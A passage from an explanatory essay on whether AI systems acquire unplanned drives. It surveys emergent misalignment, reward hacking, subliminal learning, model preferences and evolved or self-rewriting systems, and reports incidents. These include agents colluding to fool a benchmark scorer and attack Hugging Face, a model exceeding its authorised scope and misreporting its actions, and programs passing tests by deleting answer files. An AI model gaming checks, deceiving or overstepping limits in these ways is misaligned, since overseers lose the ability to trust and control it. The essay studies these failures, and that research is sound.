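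*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. The paper suggests testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in other characters as it did before. If the assistant still moved towards villainy while the other characters stayed distinct, the persona shift could happen without this damage.

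A little retraining can largely reverse this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on secure code, and its misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading beyond code, and had done less to stop the model from writing insecure code.

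Wang and colleagues warn that light retraining may not correct other kinds of misbehaviour. Their case was also easy to investigate, since they knew which behaviour to look for, could produce it reliably, and were comparing models before and after a brief change. The harmful training data was mostly artificial. Visible misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, although the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%.

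The persona explanation fits these results best. The misbehaviour depends on what the training examples imply about their author, and researchers can increase or reduce it through patterns associated with characters. There is little sign that the models steer towards particular outcomes, as a drive requires. The main tests recorded answers to questions and didn't check whether a model would find another route to an outcome if the first was blocked, so a model that recommends a Ponzi scheme may only be staying in character.

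### Cheating that spreads

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident. If they reward a model whenever its code passes certain tests, for instance, the model may learn to make the tests pass without solving the problem. Such reward hacking is a more realistic source of unplanned tendencies than training on thousands of deliberately bad answers, which developers rarely do.

Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The 44-question misalignment test found no misalignment in these models (a score of 0%), but other tests showed more deception, more made-up information and more sabotage of oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active. In November 2025, Anthropic also reported that reward hacking learned during training had spread to other misconduct.

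A model that has learned to fake a passing result has in effect learned to misreport its work, so we would expect more deception from it, and that deception may not be a new kind of behavior. Sabotaging oversight goes further, because it affects the people checking the work as well as the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of separate bugs, partly because large models can reason about how people evaluate them.

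### A preference passed on through numbers

Training data can also change a model in ways that nobody would notice by reading the data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model could pass a liking for cats to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw out replies that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student was never given the instruction about cats, but it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

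Their other results make the effect look fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original table of weights, W₀, alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank, r, sets how thin the added tables are, and α scales their effect. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. Preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks. When Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights, the preferences no longer transferred.

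The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Without any fine-tuning, the student, a Qwen model, named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, which identified it as Qwen. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Another student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under the Qwen one.

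Researchers still disagree about what these results mean. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that another team also found the effect only with low-rank training, but treated this as a clue to how it works rather than a reason to dismiss it. Its own experiments trained a series of models on one another's output, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights for a trait to pass between them, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training text, size or architecture. If that result holds up, developers could not prevent the problem just by avoiding training data from a closely related model.

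The student may not even acquire a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies always liked the animal, so a student that mentions owls more often may have picked up the concept of owls rather than a liking for them. Repeating the experiment with a teacher that hated owls would help to settle this. Either way, a favourite animal that changes with the system prompt is not a drive by the definition used here. The experiments matter because they show that people can inspect training data, find only numbers, and still miss the data's effect on a model.

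### Consistent preferences that nobody chose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for unplanned values by making models choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

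They then checked whether one set of numbers could account for a model's choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ, which measures how much the model favours it, and a variance σ², which measures how much that varies. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. If the parrot had an average utility of 1, the property right had 0, and both had a variance of one half, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent if such numbers also predict choices that the researchers did not use to calculate them.

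Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked questions with no fixed options, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest calculated utility more than 60% of the time.

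Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To compare the value a model put on lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where U is the utility of N lives. For example, if a were 1 for both Japan and the United States and b were 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life would have the same utility as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. They say that the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly.

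These preferences are unplanned, and they can be hidden from the builders and missing from the model's own reports. They could still be only a consistent way of answering questionnaires. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and they suspect this is because the models' pretraining data overlaps. Larger models were also less favourable to having their preferences changed, but Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that present models actively resist such changes.

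Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences motivate anything. They first repeated the choice experiment with seven models and also found coherent preferences, which predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for checking. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. In the prompt, they described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was near the top of that model's ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Other models judged the two entries without knowing which was which.

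The preferences did not appear to work as incentives. Entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. But the models were capable of doing better. Simply urging them to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised it to 61.2%. They also responded to some consequences, since entries written to support a generally harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

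This is strong evidence against treating every stable ranking as a drive. A drive should influence behaviour when there is a chance to bring about the outcome, and these rankings did not affect how well the models wrote. They might still affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A company that lets a chatbot advise donors should therefore still care about the chatbot's rankings.

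Coherence also depends on what researchers ask about. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge what a particular person would pay for things such as flights and hotels, and found that no single set of utilities could reproduce the answers. The models were guessing someone else's preferences, so this result does not refute Mazeika and colleagues. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices between actions with uncertain results predicted their later actions much better than the preferences they stated. Researchers looking for drives should therefore give models tasks and observe how they act.

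### Errors without an aim

Many failures of language models don't seem to serve any aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic by giving it the same problem at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 6 half the time and 12 the other half has an average of 9, which gives it a squared bias of 1, a variance of 9 and an incoherence of 90%.

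Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent it was, meaning that a larger share of its error came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, so the pattern was not just due to hard questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but no more coherent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest.

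In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

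That conclusion depends on the tasks the researchers chose. Most had a known right answer, and the researchers believe the scoring matched what people wanted. The coin agent went wrong because its training levels failed to separate the intended aim from another one, and other systems go wrong because the score itself is flawed. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit and worry that bias from badly specified objectives would come to dominate as models become more capable. Scattered wrong answers are also weak evidence about motives, since a student who guesses at random in an exam may badly want to pass.

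Incoherence is still a useful explanation to consider before attributing an agent's behavior to a drive. If an agent deletes a file it should have kept, investigators should rerun the situation many times before they look for a motive. They should compare results as well as actions, since the same drive may lead to the same result through different actions each time.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

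In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents was working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must demonstrate known security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

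*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a joint investigation of the transcripts by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agent that started the message board had concluded that its task had no legitimate solution. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the benchmark. But they mistakenly thought that the automatic scorer would disqualify an agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to understand the scorer and fool it. This was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack on Hugging Face, ahead of finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining shared resources.

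A general tendency to get a passing score, whether or not the task has been done, is a better candidate for a drive than learning how the scorer works. Learning about the scorer was a subgoal for one job, and an agent that had already passed would have had little reason to continue. In ordinary training, doing the task and passing usually go together, like the coin and the end of the level. They separate when the task is impossible, and these agents still tried to pass.

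This tendency has two of the three signs of a drive. When one way of passing seemed closed, the agents looked for others, and they continued for days. Some also sacrificed their own runs, deliberately ending them so that the rest could learn how the scorer responded. This is odd behaviour for an agent concerned only with its own score, and suggests that at least some of them were trying to help the group succeed. Others may have had little to lose, because they believed they were already disqualified.

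The evidence is weaker for the remaining sign, that a system heads for the same outcome from many different starting points. The 1,200 agents were not independent cases, because most of the activity came from a single internal model (GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5%) and the agents read one another's messages. A few early posts could have set the tone for hundreds of agents, much as a prompt calls up a persona. The agents wrote about a "collective" and about sacrifice, and an agent that read this could have taken on the role of a loyal team member.

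Some evidence comes from outside that week. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI said agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. According to The Decoder, METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat. A tendency that appears in models from several companies probably didn't come from one conversation. But tests cover a narrow range of situations, and cheating on them doesn't show what these models would do in a job with no scorer.

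Incoherence does not explain why hundreds of agents worked towards the same result. Sharing their findings may have made the group more coherent than any one agent was alone. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at a question reduces variance, and agents might get a similar benefit from correcting one another's mistakes.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) offers a simpler interpretation, that AI agents may pursue the objectives people assign them very aggressively. If so, missing limits explain the episode, and the agents need not have had a drive of their own. This is partly right, since the episode began with an assigned task. But the agents were asked to demonstrate security flaws, not to deceive the scorer, and their aim had shifted from doing the task to getting it marked complete.

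The investigators found no evidence of a buried wish to dominate or destroy. They rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive humans, and most of the deception was aimed at a program. However, almost all the activity they studied took place from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. They also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that caused an action. They used AI agents to help analyse the transcripts, and SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their caveat that these had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". The investigators could not run the main model themselves, so they could not test what it would have done if the tasks had been solvable or the message board had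 been missing.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and communicating with the user about its work.

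Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds a detail that may help to explain this. The model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. A model that learns to get past a missing file may also learn to get past a refusal by the user's computer, since both are obstacles to finishing a job. Perhaps the developers weakened the model's tendency to stay within limits when they deliberately strengthened its drive to finish tasks. OpenAI has not established the cause and plans to investigate it.

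The UK's AI Security Institute had found something similar in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. In some runs it continued after being told explicitly that anything not on a list was off limits. Sometimes the model acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope, then justified going ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

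The model did this in only 29.2% of runs, so chance or small differences in the situation had a large influence. But all its excuses were reasons to finish the job, and a merely erratic model would presumably also have made the opposite mistake, such as stopping when it had permission to go on. The result is harder to interpret because the test was a simulation, and a model that recognises a simulation may treat it as a game in which attacking is part of the role. OpenAI's standard safeguards were also switched off, so the figures do not show how often the released version would do the same.

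An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give one model several kinds of work, such as programming, bookkeeping and booking travel, and clearly prohibit a step needed to finish each job. They could vary whether the work was scored, whether the prompt cast the model as a hacker or a cautious clerk, and whether the situation looked like a test, and run each version many times. If the model usually got round the prohibition in every version, it would have a lasting drive to finish the job. If it did so mainly as the hacker, a persona would be the better explanation. If the violations were rare and followed no pattern, incoherence would be the better explanation. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the most serious incidents more deeply, asking what "motives" lay behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives.

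## Systems made by artificial evolution

Unlike a language model, a system made by artificial evolution can start from random bits, so any drives it has must come from whatever the process favours. Researchers have evolved such systems for decades, often programs and circuits small enough to take apart. They have found many surprises, but few that count as drives.

### One run on one chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first circuit evolved directly on this kind of reconfigurable chip. The chip is a grid of cells, and its memory determines what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner, which takes 1,800 bits to describe. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would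 normally time the input with a clock or with components outside the chip. Thompson provided neither, although each cell reacts about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones by itself.

The run went as follows:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the output.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It filled the other 49 places with offspring of the higher-ranked strings, often splicing two parents together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each.
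4. It went back to step 2, for 5,000 generations.

The score was

fitness = 1/10 × |k₁ × (total output during 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total output during 10 kHz bursts)|

Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit would score zero if it merely passed its input through. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so either tone could be the one that produced 5 volts.

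In the first generation, the best circuit put out 5 volts whatever the tone, and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. By generation 2,800, the best circuit separated the tones with some glitches, the last of which disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

To find out which cells mattered, he held the output of individual cells constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant, in one case severely. He suggested that they might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

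Later tests showed that the unconnected cells lie beside the paths of important signals and affect their timing. But the circuit is completely inactive during each pulse of the input, then responds within 200 billionths of a second according to how long the pulse lasted, and the investigators never found out what stores the pulse's length. Even without fully understanding the circuit, they established that every pulse resets it to a fixed state, which makes it very unlikely to go wrong after a long period of normal operation.

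Engineers can usually explain their circuits because they divide them into parts with separate jobs and limit how the parts affect one another. Thompson's procedure had no such rule and kept anything that raised the score, so the circuit came to depend on local conditions. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range of the run, but became unreliable when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

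### The oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, from ten transistors. The target was 25 kilohertz. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so at first there was nothing for selection to work on. To get the process started, Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

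fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency rewards a steady signal, and the last bracket rewards one close to the target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target. Some other circuits with high scores were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The computer measured each circuit for only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were steady enough in that time to score well. Some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings in a different way, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

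How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* exaggerates the result. It says the radio circuit produced a "reliable sine wave" almost indistinguishable from an ordinary oscillator's, but Bird and Layzell report a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency that was visibly wrong on an oscilloscope. The article then describes a hypothetical superintelligence taking over the stock exchange or the internet in the same way. The circuit does show that a process can exploit resources its builders never thought of as available. But it was not searching for a signal, and it would not have found another if someone had switched off the computers.

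### Odd solutions

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) chose 32 accounts like this from 90 submissions by the researchers involved. Because they picked the best stories, the collection can't show how often such surprises happen, but they say the most common cause is probably a score that fails to capture what the experimenter wanted.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. In one experiment, it scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring program gave every candidate full marks when there was nothing to compare. In another experiment, GenProg had to fix a program that sorted numbers. It made the program always return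 an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The program made a change that deleted the files and happened to give it a perfect score. We would suspect a person who did this of wanting to cheat, but there is no reason to think the program would have looked for the files if someone had moved them. Nearly all the cases in the collection are odd solutions of this sort. Even when an evolved system did steer persistently toward an outcome, it was usually the one the experimenters had asked for. For example, a robot arm whose main motor had failed still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round so that the whole arm turned.

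A more worrying case came from Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so he tested each new mutant separately and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again. Every test used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

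Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, but the organisms still got past him. They evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. If an organism performs such a task with probability p on each occasion, the chance that it holds back in the test and then benefits afterwards is

(1 − p) × p

which is highest, at one in four, when p is a half. He finally solved the problem by following replication rates down each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

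Ofria's test had removed the organisms that revealed their speed and left the ones that didn't. The survivors had a reflex, or a random element in their behaviour, but no representation of what Ofria was looking for, so they did not conceal anything in the sense used here. The case supports the third premise of the worry, that a tendency can pass the builders' tests unnoticed, and the system need not be intelligent for this to happen. Any developer who repeatedly discards the versions that fail a safety test could have the same problem.

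### Programs that compete to be copied

In all these experiments except Ofria's, a scoring rule outside the programs determined which of them were copied, so selection favoured self-protection only if it raised a program's score. In natural selection, which has no separate score, programs that make more surviving copies become more common, so tendencies that help them survive and spread accumulate whether or not anyone wants them.

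In 1990, Tom Ray built Tierra, a system of this second kind. It contained small programs that copied themselves within a computer's memory, with occasional errors. The system removed the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes. Ray expected to tinker, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened, but Lehman and colleagues recount that a complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

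Some of the programs were parasites, which lacked the instructions for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's instructions instead. Leaving these out made a program shorter and so quicker to copy. If a program half as long takes half the time to copy, it can double twice while its host doubles once. Starting from equal numbers, it would be about a thousand times as common after the host had doubled ten times, but parasites run short of hosts long before then. Some hosts became immune, some parasites got round the immunity, and other programs evolved that took the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves.

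This is something like a drive to persist, since the programs filled the available memory, and when one way to reproduce was blocked, another appeared. But the new ways emerged mostly through changes in the population over many generations. A single parasite followed fixed instructions and failed to reproduce if its neighbours were immune. Ray had designed the system for self-copying programs, so he was surprised by the parasitism but not by the tendency to replicate.

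Selecting programs by an outside score doesn't entirely remove the pressure to persist. In early attempts to evolve programs, the programs filled up with code that did nothing. Random changes usually do harm, and a program made mostly of useless code is less likely to be changed somewhere important, so its offspring are more likely to work. In another case, researchers let a population evolve its own mutation rate, expecting better results, and the rate fell to zero. That helped in the short run but stopped any further improvement. In both cases, selection favoured resistance to change although no one had asked for it. None of these programs tried to resist change, but the same pressure would apply to a system that could.

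### Contraception, foxes and sheepdogs

People who worry about AI often point to humans as an example of evolution producing creatures with sophisticated drives. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more descendants, but most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. They want sex, good food, respect and the welfare of the children they have. For most of human history, wanting these things tended to produce descendants. Then contraception let people have sex without having children, and vast numbers chose to use it. Similarly, the coin agent's habit of going right served the purpose of its training until someone moved the coin.

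Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the reply to the counting argument, also objects to this comparison. Natural selection could only adjust genes, which lay down the rough plan of a brain and what it finds rewarding. A person's particular values then develop over a lifetime of learning. Training a neural network directly adjusts the weights that produce its behaviour after every batch of examples. It may therefore be more like a person's learning than like the evolution of the species.

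Pope's objection is a good reason not to treat the human case as a forecast for trained networks. But the coin agent learned the wrong aim through ordinary training, so the objection does not show that training avoids the problem. It also applies less to systems that people do evolve, especially if evolution produces a learner that then acquires its own habits. Even then, the people running the process can change the score when they see something they dislike, as Ofria did.

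Domestication is a more encouraging comparison because people did the selecting. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, and within a few decades many of the foxes sought out human company. Breeders can produce friendly animals through selection without understanding how those animals work.

Selective breeding can also produce a disposition that is friendly enough but directed at the wrong thing. Some sheepdogs with no sheep to herd will herd children or chase cars. Owners can deal with this because they see it happen and the dog is less capable than they are. Belyaev's foxes, which were bred for tameness, also could not recognise a tameness test and behave differently afterwards. Selective breeding gives the least assurance about a system that can tell when it is being tested.

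### Will machines leave our animal heritage behind?

J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, claims that future AI systems will be "constructed entirely of human ideas". They won't inherit drives such as sexual jealousy or the instinct for rank that lets people in authority override others' consciences. But he also claims that evolution will act on AI systems "whether or not we want" it to. Designs that lead to more copies will become more common, even if they are copied only because people find them useful enough to buy. He therefore expects that, in the long run, few AI systems will lack a basic motivation to reproduce.

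The claims can both be true, because the first is about where the systems start and the second is about what happens to them later. But the second makes the first much less reassuring, because a machine with no animal past could still acquire the habits that competition rewards, as the programs in Tierra did. Human ideas are also less wholesome material than Hall suggests. He says that people could choose the best of them, but developers have trained language models on enormous amounts of writing, good and bad, and the villains in it seem to be one source of the models' misbehaviour.

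Hall sees the tension but thinks evolution could favour good behaviour. He cites Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs that cooperated with other cooperators did better than those that exploited everyone. He suggests that AI systems might be able to prove to one another that they are trustworthy, and that since they would not expect to die, they would have to live longer with the consequences of a broken promise. He would also start them with traits that a self-improving system would have no reason to discard, such as an understanding of economics.

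He gives an economic reason for such systems to keep cooperating with people, which is that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at making everything. For example, you might be able to make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. If you then swap 12 widgets for his eight doohickeys, you have 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has 12 widgets instead of the eight he could have made himself.

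The example shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not that it is better than taking his workshop and using it to make widgets eight times as fast. People mostly refrain from this because of law, conscience and the risk of losing the fight. Hall himself warns that AI systems may differ in ability much more than people do, which could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours.

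In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) accepts something close to Hall's second claim but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that natural selection operates wherever systems vary and compete, and that species that are selfish towards other species usually have the advantage. He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to produce AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

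The word "selfish" has a special meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the argument, applies the word to any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. A system that automates a task and leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it has no idea what a human is, and so did the word processors that replaced typists. The argument can therefore be right that people will lose control to machines without giving any reason to expect the machines to have drives. Deception and power-seeking would be better evidence of a drive, but competition favours them only if they give a system an advantage.

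In one experiment in Lehman and colleagues' collection, artificial evolution produced either Hall's result or Hendrycks's, depending on the terms of competition. Sara Mitri's team evolved small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, and could flash a blue light. Where the conditions favoured altruism, the robots evolved to signal where the food was. In some other cases, robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, and their competitors then evolved to flash it beside the poison.

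The people who buy, copy and retire AI systems will set many of the conditions that determine which traits spread. If buyers can't tell an honest product from one that fakes its results, the cheaper or more impressive one will spread, but honest products will have an advantage if buyers can tell the difference and care about it. Hendrycks therefore proposes limits on what AI agents can do, institutions that encourage cooperation, and more care over the motivations that developers build in. AI development also differs from natural selection in that developers can change a trait on purpose between versions, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

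### Agents that rewrite themselves

In the newest evolved systems, a language model proposes the changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a programming agent that edits its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the new system makes the change and then tests it.

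The agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which supplies its tools and organises its work. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the code evolves. The system keeps an archive that starts with one agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

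After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. Its changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, the evolved agent still did better than the original, solving 59.5% of the problems compared with 19%.

The evolved part of this system is much easier to inspect than Thompson's circuit. It is ordinary program code, and the archive records every change, so an investigator who found an unwanted behavior could look for the version in which it first appeared. But the language model is opaque, and any hidden drive it has would be present in every agent and could also influence the changes it proposes.

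The agents face two kinds of selection. An outside test scores them, as in Thompson's run. But an agent must also be able to edit code to enter the archive, so it survives only if it can produce further versions, as in Tierra. The agents cannot alter the archive or the rules for choosing parents.

Zhang and colleagues warn that misaligned behaviour could grow over successive generations if the tests don't cover everything people care about. For example, if each rewrite had a hypothetical 2% chance of adding a harmful habit that the tests don't penalise, 20 successive rewrites would have about a one-in-three chance of adding at least one. The researchers ran the agents in isolation with strict time limits, monitored their changes, and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

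They also made a preliminary attempt to use the system to reduce hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up. A programming agent might, for example, invent a record of tests it never ran. If the score depends on a detector for such records, a rewrite that disables the detector can score as well as one that makes the agent honest. This is the same kind of failure as GenProg's deleted answer files. One such rewrite would not be enough to infer a drive to deceive, but the agent's records would still be false.

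More recent systems let the agents change more of the process. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while it works. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, systems that can modify even the procedure they use to make modifications.

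None of this amounts to a drive to survive, and people still start these runs and can stop them. But there would be more reason to expect such a drive if agents also controlled which versions the system copied and how much computing time each received. Systems that can plan would then be under pressure closer to that in Tierra. Developers can avoid this by keeping the tests, the archive and the power to make copies out of the agents' reach.

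## Systems derived from brain scans

A copied brain would have drives from the moment it started running, because the person it came from had them, whereas trained and evolved systems begin without drives and may acquire some later. If the copy is faithful, the second premise of the worry, that the process can produce lasting drives nobody specified, is almost true by definition. Whether those drives would be hidden is harder to say. Everyone knows that people get jealous, but perhaps nobody knows how jealous the copied person is, or how that jealousy would affect the copy's behavior in circumstances no human has lived in. An unfaithful copy raises a further problem, since it might have damaged versions of human drives.

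### From a preserved brain to a running copy

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the plan that the field still uses as its reference point. It comes down to five steps:

1. Preserve the brain chemically, so that its fine structure survives handling.
2. Scan it. The most plausible method is to cut the brain into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope, which destroys the original.
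3. Trace every neuron through the stack of images, find the synapses and identify the types of cell.
4. Model each part in software, with numbers for how it responds to signals and how its connections change with use.
5. Run the model on a large enough computer, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

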